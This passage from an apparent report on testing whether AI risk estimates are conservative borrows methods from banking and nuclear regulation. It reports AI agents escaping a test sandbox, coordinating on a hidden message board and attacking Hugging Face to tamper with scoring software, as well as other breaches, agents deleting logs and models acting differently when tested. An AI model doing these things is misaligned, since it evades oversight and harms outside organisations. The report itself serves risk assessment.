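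For a whole-pipeline test, the developer therefore needs a second figure, a limit that the year's outcome has a stated chance of staying within. This works well for common harms. Suppose the conservative estimate for the 100 criminal groups assumes that each attempt has a 0.05 probability of success, so that 1,000 attempts would produce 50 successes on average. If attempts are independent, then under this estimate there will be 62 or fewer successes in at least 95% of years, so a year with 63 or more breaches the limit.

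Counting breaches doesn't work for rare disasters. The 95th-percentile loss is zero whether a disaster has a 1% chance of happening or a 1 in 10,000 chance, so breach counts can't distinguish between two pipelines whose estimates of the most important danger differ a hundredfold.

A developer would also have far fewer comparisons. SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios would produce nine outcomes a year, so collecting 250 would take almost 28 years. If a developer has 20 independent comparisons and claims 95% confidence, the Basel Committee's formula puts up to two breaches in the green zone, three to five in amber, and six or more in red. A sound pipeline with the permitted 5% rate of underestimates would fall outside the green zone about 8% of the time. A pipeline with a 10% rate would stay in the green zone 68% of the time, and one with a 20% rate would stay in it 21% of the time. With only five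 comparisons and no breach, the true rate of underestimates could still be as high as 45%.

A developer can get more out of scarce data by also testing at a less extreme level. The Basel Committee does this for individual trading desks, which have to stay within 12 breaches at the 99% level and 30 at the 97.5% level. A developer could likewise publish the pipeline's median estimate, which outcomes should exceed half the time. If ten out of ten outcomes are higher, the median is almost certainly too low, since this would happen only once in 1,024 sets of ten if the median were correct. Passing this test would be less informative, because a pipeline can be right about ordinary years and badly wrong about the worst ones.

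Banks also run a test that needs no forecast. Each day they put the actual movements in market prices into the risk model and check whether it reproduces the profit or loss that the trading desk's own pricing system gives for the same positions. To get a green result, the two series need a rank correlation above 0.80 and similar distributions over 250 days. A poor match suggests that the risk model omits something that affects the desk's profits. AI analysts could similarly enter what investigators found about a past ransomware campaign, such as the number of attackers, their attempts and the defences they met, and check whether the pipeline produces roughly the loss that occurred. If it gives $2M for a campaign that cost $20M, it has probably left out a kind of damage.

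### A trial in which AI helped less than forecasters expected

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best whole-pipeline comparison so far for biological risk. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work alone, in a Massachusetts laboratory, on tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. To complete the core sequence of tasks, they had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

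Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Benchmarks had suggested a larger effect, since leading models outperform experts on written questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Forecasters had also expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey that Parry, Williams and colleagues conducted before the results came in. The 77 respondents were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and experts in biosecurity and virology.

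| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |

The median forecast of 27% success with AI was too high for these conditions. By an exact calculation, four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to 11.5%. Chance could explain the gap between the forecast of 12% without AI and the result. The forecasters also expected AI to multiply success by 27/12 = 2.25, which is inside the confidence interval, so the trial doesn't rule it out. A pipeline that used the forecast rates would have overestimated novices' success, but the trial doesn't show whether 2.25 is too high for a pipeline that multiplies a baseline by an uplift ratio.

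The lack of a significant difference does not show that AI gave no uplift. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, because so few people finished. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. There were also signs that AI helped. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and an analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A conservative uplift ratio for these novices and models should therefore start near the top of that interval, at about 2.6, rather than at 0.79 or 1.

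The result also applies only to a narrow range of conditions. Participants weren't allowed to study between sessions, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. An attacker might also have many months. But the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which made that part easier than it would be in reality. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate worst-case risk. AI systems have also improved since the summer of 2025, so the trial can't validate an estimate for the systems of late 2026.

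This was only one case in which people overestimated the effect of AI, but *Forecasting Social Science* reports that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects found in experiments generally, based on 66 projects with known results. A pipeline built on such forecasts may be conservative about trial results, but it isn't necessarily conservative about how AI will progress or what attackers will do.

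### Incidents in which AI agents reached real systems

The most serious case in the other direction happened in July 2026, when several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment, got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found in the records. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately shared a message board that one of them had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring software worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

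On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which its models breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

One earlier assessment had come close. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. That description fits the message board well, but not the attack on another company.

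METR deserves credit for the warning, but "plausibly" is hard to score because it could mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance. The incident therefore can't show that METR's estimate was too low, just as a summer without incidents couldn't have shown that it was too high. The incidents would have tested a numerical estimate. For example, a pipeline might have put the chance of an AI agent breaking into an outside company during tests at no more than 1% a year for each of the four developers. If the developers were independent, the chance of incidents at two or more of them in the same year would then be at most about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. The pipeline's defenders could reply that the developers aren't independent because they test similar systems in similar ways. That might explain why two incidents happened close together, but then the pipeline should have included the shared cause.

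Whether the incidents would count as breaches also depends on the domain of use. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. It was also running with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. A pipeline that estimates the harm from released systems with their safeguards on would have excluded these incidents. Its estimate might have been correct for the systems it covered even though Hugging Face was hacked. Testing without safeguards is necessary for a conservative estimate of ability, and these incidents show that such tests can cause harm. A developer's domain of use should therefore include its own tests.

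The incidents are much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen. The 700 agents that joined the attack copied one another, so they don't count as 700 independent failures. The investigation covered only 7–13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. A reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* noted that the investigators couldn't query the main model, so they couldn't rerun it to see how often it would do the same. Even the developer may not know that an outcome has occurred. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

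### What near misses can test

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Each was a near miss. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can be used to check a pipeline's estimates for the early steps of a scenario. This requires the pipeline to give an estimate for every step, not just for the final harm.

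Suppose a pipeline gives upper estimates for 100,000 test runs, and the developer then counts what happened. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Upper estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains access it shouldn't have | 100 | 160 |
| It reaches the internet | 10 | 25 |
| It enters another company's system | 1 | 3 |
| It causes serious harm | 0.01 | 0 |

The pipeline has failed, even though nobody has suffered serious harm. If runs are independent, chance can't plausibly explain 160 events where the upper estimate was 100, or 25 where it was 10. The three entries into other companies' systems, where the upper estimate was one, would be weaker evidence by themselves, because an average of one gives three or more about 8% of the time. The counts also help locate the error. Agents gained access 1.6 times as often as the upper estimate, and those with access reached the internet about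 16% of the time instead of 10%. If the estimate for the last step is right, the estimate for serious harm should rise from 0.01 to at least 0.03.

Near misses can't test the last step. By the zero-failure bound, three entries without serious harm are compatible with a chance of serious harm as high as 63% per entry, whereas the pipeline used 1%. An analyst still needs a bounding value for that step or other evidence about it.

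Counts of near misses also depend on how hard people look. A developer that starts monitoring twice as many runs may record twice as many near misses with no change in risk, so it should report near misses as a share of monitored runs. After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies. If companies also logged uneventful runs, analysts could calculate the share that were near misses.

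Forecasts that resolve early can be used in a similar way. In a 2022 tournament, 169 people forecast both long-term dangers and near-term events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checks their answers to 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Their near-term record therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's view of the long-term dangers, and it can't show that either view is right.

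### Choosing the comparisons in advance

After an incident, it is easy to find an old prediction that resembles it. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader wrote that people had long predicted such behaviour in broad terms, but admitted to not having predicted the details accurately. A vague enough warning will match almost any incident, and its author can call it a success without having said how likely the incident was.

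The wet-lab trial shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. Hong and colleagues registered the core sequence as their main outcome before the participants started, and AI made no clear difference to it. If they had chosen their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported cell culture among the people who attended nearly every session, where 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it. That difference would arise by chance only 2.5% of the time. A developer keen to show low risk would prefer the core-sequence result, while a critic would prefer the one for cell culture. The team tested the core sequence and four single tasks in two sets of participants, making ten comparisons in all. If these were independent and AI had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level.

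A developer can prevent this by registering the estimate, the data source, the dates and the result that would count as a breach before the outcome of each comparison is known. The comparisons have to cover every scenario in the pipeline, because comparing only incidents that reached the news would turn up mostly underestimates. Comparisons that the developer couldn't complete should count as breaches, as they do for banks.

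Murray and colleagues give an example that would suit such a register. If a pipeline predicts that AI will raise yearly damage tenfold and the yearly figures show no visible effect, analysts should review the pipeline. The opposite result matters more for a test of conservatism, for example if the pipeline predicts a 50% rise and damage rises by 200%. In both cases, the developer should say beforehand how it will separate the effect of AI from other changes, since damage could also rise because a new kind of software has a serious flaw.

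Analysts can also register in advance how a result would change their final estimate. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of a major disease outbreak caused by people in 2028, and then for the chance they would give if a repeat of the 2025 trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a new trial finds a fivefold uplift, forecasters who leave their estimates at 0.3% will have to explain why. After the forecasters learned the actual results of the 2025 trial, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of the 65 who answered again didn't change their forecasts. The answers suggest that most of their uncertainty about outbreaks concerns things the trial didn't measure.

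### Correcting the pipeline after a breach

A single breach doesn't prove that a pipeline is unsound, because a 95% bound should fail once in every 20 comparisons. The size of the breach also matters. Under the Basel Committee's zones, a loss of $1 above VaR counts the same as a loss of $1 billion above it, but an AI estimate that is 5% too low is a much smaller problem than one that is 50 times too low. Developers should set a size above which a single breach is enough to suspend the pipeline.

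The first response should be to raise the estimate, without waiting to find the cause. Banks multiply their modelled risk by a factor that sets how much capital they must hold. The factor is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 after five breaches, and 2.00 in the red zone. Five breaches in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days rather than the intended 99%. For a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 13% higher than the 98% loss, which matches the increase from 1.50 to 1.70. The Basel Committee notes that distributions with longer tails may need larger increases, and most AI harms have long tails.

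A developer can often calculate the increase from the breach itself. Suppose the 100 criminal groups make 1,000 attempts and succeed 80 times, when the limit for a breach was 63. The conservative probability of success was 0.05 and the observed rate is 0.08, but the true rate could be higher still. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.096, so the conservative estimate of the yearly loss rises from $25M to

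100 × 10 × 0.096 × $0.5M = $48M.

Next, the analysts have to find the cause, just as banks must document and explain every breach, including those in the green zone. The cause could be bad luck, a wrong input, a missing link between inputs or a mechanism nobody had thought of, and each calls for a different response. Changing the probability of success would be a mistake if the groups had really made 1,600 attempts at the old rate of 0.05. This year's estimated loss would be the same either way, but next year's forecast would be wrong if the number of attempts changed. The analysts should also look for the same mistake in other scenarios, because a faulty conversion from test scores to probabilities would affect all of them.

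If no one can find the cause, the developer should stop using the pipeline for that kind of risk and fall back on prescribed assumptions, such as that the AI system has the dangerous ability and its safeguards fail. Similarly, a bank's trading desk with too many breaches has to calculate its capital with a standard formula. It can't return to its own risk model until it has met the limits on breaches over the past 12 months and the model reproduces the desk's profits and losses closely enough.

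The repaired pipeline also has to pass new comparisons. Analysts should rerun it on all the earlier cases to check that the repair hasn't made other estimates too low. They can't count the breach as a success for the new version, because they changed the pipeline to fit it. If developers revise their pipelines several times a year, as the pace of AI progress may require, no version will be compared with many outcomes. They can keep more of the evidence by repairing one part at a time and recording which earlier comparisons didn't depend on that part.

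## Allowing for failure modes not yet identified or understood

A breach can show that a pipeline left something out, but only after the harm has happened. Until then, it is uncertain whether the pipeline includes every way that harm can arise, which is called completeness uncertainty. Experience with aircraft suggests that omissions deserve as much attention as errors in the listed parts. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. The causes lay in earlier steps, such as identifying hazards and setting the requirements. For example, before the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, nobody had dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

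The right treatment depends on what people know about the failure:

- An unlisted failure is one that nobody has put into the pipeline, usually because nobody has thought of it. It needs an allowance that doesn't depend on knowing what the failure is.
- An unexplained failure has already happened, but nobody knows why. It needs a provisional rate until someone finds the cause.
- An untestable failure is one that people can describe but can't safely or realistically produce. For example, an AI system might behave well until it controls a power grid, and no developer can hand over a grid to find out. It needs a scenario of its own, with a bounding value for its probability that doesn't fall when the system passes other tests.

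Widening the ranges of the listed inputs does not account for unlisted failures. A pipeline adds up the harm from its scenarios, so leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose analysts raise their estimate for the 100 criminal groups from $15M to $72M, the bound they can defend with 95% confidence. A missing route of attack still adds nothing to the total, even if they run the simulation 100,000 times. The wider margin may happen to cover a missing route that causes $4M a year, but not one that causes $400M, because analysts set the margin using their uncertainty about attackers, success rates and damage, which is unrelated to how much harm the missing route causes.

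Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. They add that nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

### Estimating how often new kinds of failure appear

Developers can measure how often testing still turns up something new. Suppose a red team reports 200 failures, reviewers sort them into types, and 14 types appear only once. Take each finding in turn and imagine that it came last. It would have been new if no other finding was of the same type, which is true of 14 of the 200. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new type is therefore

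14 / 200 = 7%.

This is the Good-Turing estimate. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to codebreaking work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, which Good reported in 1953.

The 7% is a best estimate, and the 95% upper bound is about 40%. That bound combines a standard limit on the sampling error in the 14 with a result by McAllester and Ortiz, cited in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that limits how far the true chance is likely to be from its average. The bound is loose because it has to hold for any pattern of failures, but the estimate alone can be badly misleading. For example, the estimate would be zero if every observed type had appeared at least twice.

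The estimate is also a share of findings, not of sessions. If the 200 findings came from 10,000 sessions, with at most one per session, then about 0.14% of future sessions, or 1,400 in a million, would show a type of failure that testing missed. The calculation does not measure severity, so one of those 1,400 failures could do more harm than all the others together.

The result depends on how reviewers define a type of failure. If they decide that 6 of the 14 are variants of more common failures, the estimate falls to 4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) suggests one definition that suits a release decision, in which a failure is new if the developer's existing fixes wouldn't deal with it.

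Li and colleagues also address the problem of when to stop testing. A developer who checks an ordinary 95% bound after every session, and stops as soon as it looks good, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Their bound stays valid whenever the developer stops. To test a candidate value u, such as a 1% chance that the next session shows a new failure, the method follows an imaginary gambler who bets that the true chance is lower. Each session multiplies the gambler's money by

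1 + λ × (u − N),

where N is 1 if the session showed a new failure and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If the true chance is at least u, the gambler can't expect to gain, and has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. When the money reaches $20, the developer can therefore rule out u with 95% confidence.

With u at 1% and the largest bet, this takes 302 sessions in a row without a new failure. But a single new failure would lose 99% of the money, so Li and colleagues divide the money among bets of many sizes and starting times. On records of real coding agents, their method gave tighter bounds than Good-Turing, even when the Good-Turing bound was valid for only one check.

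All these estimates assume that future use will resemble the use that was sampled. A red team searches for failures, so its findings may differ from those of ordinary users. Li and colleagues extend their method to tests with a different mix of tasks, but the developer must know how the mixes differ. The extension can't correct for attackers who invent new tactics after release, or for an AI system that misbehaves only when it isn't being tested. So a high rate of new failure types is good evidence that the list is incomplete, but a low rate is reassuring only about the kind of use the developer sampled.

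### Putting doubt into the estimate

Analysts can also add their doubt about a claim directly to the estimate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines an informal version of this from the licensing of the UK's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Experts couldn't agree that the software in the reactor's main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, so the safety case relied on once in 1,000. Some of those involved seemed to reason that the weaker claim was conservative enough to treat as true.

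To see when this is justified, suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's probability of failure is at most 0.001 per use. The expert has given no information about the other 1%, so the most pessimistic assumption is that the system always fails in that case. Within the 99%, the most pessimistic value is exactly 0.001. The overall probability of failure is then

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.

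For a claimed limit y and a doubt x, this becomes

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

The result, about 0.011, is 11 times the claimed limit, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. Even if the expert were 99% confident that the system never fails, the conservative value would still be 0.01. To support a value of 0.001 by claiming a limit of 0.0001, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident.

Successful use can reduce the value quickly, because a system that always fails can't succeed even once. Bishop and colleagues worked out the most pessimistic value after different numbers of successes, for an expert who starts with 99% confidence in a limit of 0.0005:

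| Uses without a failure | Conservative probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 |
| 1 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.000504 |

The value never falls below 0.0005, because the expert has not said how likely lower probabilities are. If the expert also gives a 50% chance that the system has no faults, the value falls to 0.00019 after 1,000 successes.

These improvements require the uses to be representative and the checker to catch every failure. More successes can't remove doubt about those two conditions. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI system recognises tests and behaves differently in real use. Passing 10,000 tests wouldn't reduce that chance, so a conservative estimate of the probability of failure in real use couldn't fall below 1%.

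Bishop and colleagues also warn against reusing the value to calculate a different measure of reliability. If an analyst treated 0.011 as the failure probability in each of 1,000 independent uses, at least one failure would seem almost certain, but the worst case that fits the expert's original belief gives a chance of about 64%.

For money, there is a further problem. A probability can't exceed 1, but a yearly loss has no such ceiling, so even a small doubt makes the conservative average unlimited unless the analyst can show a maximum. Suppose analysts believe with 95% confidence that the groups' expected yearly loss is at most $72M, and can show that it can't exceed $2 billion. The conservative average is

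0.95 × $72M + 0.05 × $2,000M ≈ $168M.

The maximum now accounts for $100M of the estimate, so it needs better support than a guess.

### Limits that hold whatever goes wrong

A maximum is most useful if it doesn't depend on how the failure happens. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers define the conditions in which a system stays safe and add a simple external guard to keep the system within them. A reactor's guard doesn't need a detailed model of the core, only a few measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow.

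An AI developer could do something similar with money. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices from an account that holds at most $50,000, which staff refill once a week. The agent can't pay out more than $2.6M a year, whether it fails because of an invented invoice, a fraudster's hidden instructions or something nobody has thought of. The bank has to enforce this limit, because training the agent to respect it would rely on the same system that might fail. Bloomfield and Rushby compare safeguards that only adjust the AI model to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

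The limit covers only harm that has to pass through the account, and the same agent might also leak customer records or agree to a ruinous contract. Limits on misuse are harder to set, because people can pass on an AI system's advice. A developer can restrict a biology tool to 500 vetted researchers, but one of them could share its answers or lose a password.

Somebody also has to show that the limit works. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026, so a claim that isolation made outside harm impossible would have been wrong. Analysts can use the formula for doubt here too. If they are 99% confident in the $2.6M limit, and the company has only $40M to lose if it fails, the conservative average is

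0.99 × $2.6M + 0.01 × $40M ≈ $3M.

The doubt adds little in this example because the loss is still limited when the first barrier fails. If the second limit were $4 billion, the result would be about $43M.

### Narrowing the domain of use

Developers who can't put an upper limit on the risk from a failure may be able to exclude the conditions in which it would arise. Carmakers do this when they restrict automated driving to certain roads, speeds and weather. An AI developer could restrict its claim about risk to a coding assistant that has no internet access and is available only to vetted companies. This would leave fewer ways for harm to arise and let testers match their sample more closely to real use.

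But narrowing the claim doesn't change how people use the system. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people find imaginative uses for systems, and that general-purpose models are built into applications whose conditions the models' developers don't know. US aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and consider software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. A risk claim about a general-purpose AI model has no such context unless the developer supplies one.

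The developer therefore has to enforce the boundary and measure how often people cross it. If 3% of the coding assistant's requests fall outside the stated domain, the estimate doesn't cover them, and they could account for most of the risk. If a model's weights are public, the developer can't enforce any boundary, so the domain has to include whatever people might do with the model.

### Treating an unexplained failure as present

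When testers can't explain a failure, they should assume that every deployment has it, at the worst rate they have observed. Suppose an agent deletes its activity logs in 3 of 1,000 runs in one batch of tests, and in none of 4,000 runs in four other batches. The average rate is 0.06%, but something about the first batch may have caused the deletions, and nobody knows whether real use will resemble that batch. The provisional rate should therefore be at least 0.3%, or 0.77% if the analyst uses the 95% upper bound for the first batch.

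If the worst batch of tests was worse only by chance, using its rate overestimates the risk, which is the safer error. The rate could still be too low if real conditions are worse than those in any of the tests. Analysts also have to assume how harmful an unexplained behavior is. For example, deleted logs might be harmless tidying or an attempt to hide something, and a conservative estimate should use the most harmful explanation that fits the evidence.

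The provisional rate should stay until someone can produce the failure at will, remove the suspected cause and show that the failure stops. It should stay even if the failure disappears after an update, because the update may have changed only when the failure occurs. For example, if the agent now deletes logs only during long tasks, short tests will miss the deletions.

This rule could discourage developers from looking for strange behaviour, since each discovery raises the estimate. A regulator can reduce this effect by fixing the amount of testing in advance and requiring the developer to report every unexplained result. The rule also gives developers a reason to investigate these results, because a good explanation may lower the estimate.

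### Writing scenarios for harms that haven't happened

Analysts can also look for failures missing from their list. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. To imagine more catastrophes, they propose repeated rounds in which one team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including the points at which someone could have prevented it. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates its probability and the loss it would cause.

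The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In one request, it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The request specified the amount of explosive and the wind speed.

Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with an analyst who doesn't write scenarios and notices an imagined risk only with probability π. On average, that analyst's estimate of the yearly loss is too low by

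(1 − π) × yearly frequency × loss per event.

If a catastrophe would happen once in 100 years and cost $500M, and the analyst has a 20% chance of noticing it anyway, the shortfall is 0.8 × 0.01 × $500M = $4M a year.

Keeping the writers and underwriters separate helps prevent the opposite error, in which a vivid story makes an unlikely event seem probable. But the underwriters have no outcomes to check their estimates against, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

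The process can bring an estimate closer to the true risk, but it doesn't produce an upper bound. Carpenter and colleagues exclude unimagined events from their estimate by definition, and they warn that analysts who have written many scenarios may become overconfident about what they have missed. Writers may also favour events that resemble familiar ones. A misaligned AI system might prefer harmful actions that humans haven't imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems.

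Two teams that work separately can provide a rough estimate of how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios and the other lists 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all the scenarios there are, the total is 60, and 10 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many they catch again. The method assumes that the teams' searches are independent. Teams with similar training tend to think of the same scenarios, so the true number missing is probably higher.

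### Events beyond the design basis

A nuclear plant's design basis is the range of conditions and events that it must withstand without exceeding authorised limits. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Basis Analysis* (2022), the conservative analysis in UK safety cases usually covers only faults that have serious potential consequences and start more often than once in 100,000 years. Including all rarer faults could make the rules too onerous, so operators examine these using probabilistic studies and a separate severe accident analysis.

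The Fukushima disaster of 2011 shows why the further analysis matters. The tsunami was larger than the plant was designed to withstand, and it flooded the plant and disabled the power supply for cooling the reactors. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force judged that the choice of design tsunami had been too optimistic and had not fully accounted for the historical record, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Going Beyond the ‘Design-Basis Event’*.

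Tsunamis were on the list of hazards at Fukushima, but the bounding value for wave size was too low. The result was similar to leaving a failure off the list, because conservative calculations for a smaller wave gave no assurance about a larger one. Planners in New Orleans made a comparable choice when they excluded some historic hurricanes from their flood calculations as outliers.

A larger design wave would have corrected that one value. The task force also wanted plants to prepare for events beyond the design basis, since extraordinary circumstances or limited knowledge can always produce one. AI developers can prepare similarly, with a tested procedure to withdraw a system, cancel access and warn people at risk. This can reduce the harm from a failure nobody predicted, though it can't take back model weights that people have downloaded or information they have learned. A risk estimate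 should assume the procedure works only as well as drills have shown, so if a developer takes six hours to shut down a system in a drill, the estimate shouldn't assume ten minutes.

### Whether the allowance is a measurement or a policy choice

Part of an allowance for unknown failures can come from data. Suppose analysts compare their old scenario lists with later events and find that 10 of 40 incidents matched none of the scenarios. The 95% upper bound on the missing share is about 39%, so the lists may have covered as little as 61% of incidents. If the missing incidents cost as much on average as the others, the analysts can raise the groups' $72M to

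$72M / 0.61 ≈ $118M.

Another analyst could repeat this calculation and get the same answer, which supports the view that the allowance is a measurement. The calculation uses a second 95% bound, so the joint confidence may be only 90%.

The opposing view is that data can't supply the important part of this allowance. Past surprises don't show how much harm an unprecedented catastrophe would do, or how often a much more capable AI system will surprise people. Someone has to choose a number, and the choice affects the result. In Bishop and colleagues' formula, reducing the doubt from 1% to 0.1% lowers the conservative value from 0.011 to 0.002. How much confidence to require is also a question for society. After Sizewell B, members of a UK study group suggested that operators should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in their safety claims, but regulators had not adopted the idea when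 Bishop and colleagues wrote.

The allowance for unidentified failure modes can be measured, under known assumptions, for failures that testing or past records can sample. For other failures, the allowance is a policy choice. A regulator should make that choice openly, because a developer has an interest in a small allowance. The risk estimate should list the two amounts on separate lines so that readers don't mistake the chosen amount for a measured one.

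People can disagree about whether a pipeline with no allowance for unknown failure modes is conservative. Regulators accept design basis analysis as conservative for a stated set of faults, which suggests that such a pipeline can be too. An invented multiplier could also give the impression that someone had measured the unknown risk. But the claim that an estimate is unlikely to be below the true risk covers all harm, including harm from unlisted failures. Jackson and colleagues consider lower-bound estimates useful for comparing interventions but less suitable for setting thresholds or assuring safety.

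An estimate with no allowance for unidentified failure modes supports only a conditional claim, such as "at most $72M a year from the listed kinds of attack". A regulator can use that claim if access limits and emergency procedures address the failure modes it leaves out, but the condition has to be stated whenever the figure is. The Center for Progressive Reform describes communities that misread a safety figure. They build behind levees designed for a 100-year storm, believing that they are safe for a century, but the design leaves a 1% chance of flooding every year, or 26% over 30 years.

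## Independent review, certification and withdrawal

A developer benefits from a low risk estimate, so an independent reviewer should check that the estimate is conservative before a regulator relies on it. The reviewer must be able to reproduce the estimate from the developer's records, and approval must lapse when those records no longer describe the pipeline in use.

### What the reviewer needs

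The NRC wants reactor companies to document an evaluation model so fully that a qualified engineer can understand it without asking the people who wrote it. The company provides a roadmap to the documents. For every test, it explains why it chose that test and what counted as success. For every formula, it gives the origin and the limits within which the formula applies. A file on an AI risk pipeline could meet the same standard if it contained:

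- the claim, with its figure of merit, domain of use, α and expiry date;
- the frozen version of the pipeline, including the prompts, the experts' answers and the exact version of any AI grader;
- the register of errors, with the direction, size and evidence for each;
- the results of every reference test and whole-pipeline test, including failures and abandoned tests;
- the method of combining the inputs, with evidence for any independence it assumes;
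- the allowance for unidentified failures, with measured and chosen amounts on separate lines;
- a list of every known optimism, even if the developer thinks that other assumptions outweigh it.

The file has to include failed tests because a faulty component will eventually pass if the developer tests it often enough. If a faulty grader has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, and the developer runs ten independent tests and submits only the best result, the grader has a 65% chance of looking sound. The separate list of optimistic assumptions lets the reviewer see whether the developer has used one cautious assumption to excuse several optimistic ones.

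The short register below covers the 100 criminal groups. The analysts bounded the groups' yearly loss at $72M with 95% confidence. The evidence is invented.

| Part | Pushes the estimate | Effect on the $72M | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups use AI | Up | $44M if only 40 do | Investigators found AI tools in 40 groups | Kept, since the others may start |
| Each group makes 10 attempts | Down | $94M if they make 13 | Insurers' records | Open |
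| Number of groups and damage are independent | Down | $107M if they rise together | None | Open |
| Probability of success is at most 0.056 | Unknown | Unknown | Experts' limits were too low on 1 of 20 questions with known answers | Open |
| No unlisted kinds of attack | Down | $118M if 39% of incidents are missing | 10 of 40 past incidents matched no scenario | Separate allowance of $46M |

A reviewer should not certify the $72M bound on the basis of this register. If the groups make 13 attempts each and their number rises with the damage, the bound is about $139M. Even if the developer could show that only 40 groups will use AI, the bound would be about $85M. The experts' limit also needs better support, because one miss in 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%, but the calculation allows for only 2.5%.

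### The order of review

NRC reviewers first check that the submission is complete. If it isn't, they send the company a letter listing what is missing and don't start the detailed review. The lead reviewer also identifies which specialists the review needs, some of whom may have to come from outside the agency.

An AI reviewer could follow a similar order, with the cheapest checks first:

| Step | Finding that should stop the review |
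|---|---|
| Check that the file is complete | A part is missing, or the test results come from another version |
| Read the claim | The domain of use leaves out common uses of the system |
| Rerun the pipeline | The reviewer can't reproduce the estimate |
| Check the register | An influential part has no stated direction or no evidence |
| Repeat reference tests | A part fails, or the developer left out earlier failures |
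| Check the bound on capability | Scores were still rising when testing stopped, but the developer treated the last one as a limit |
| Check the combination | The estimate relies on independence without evidence |
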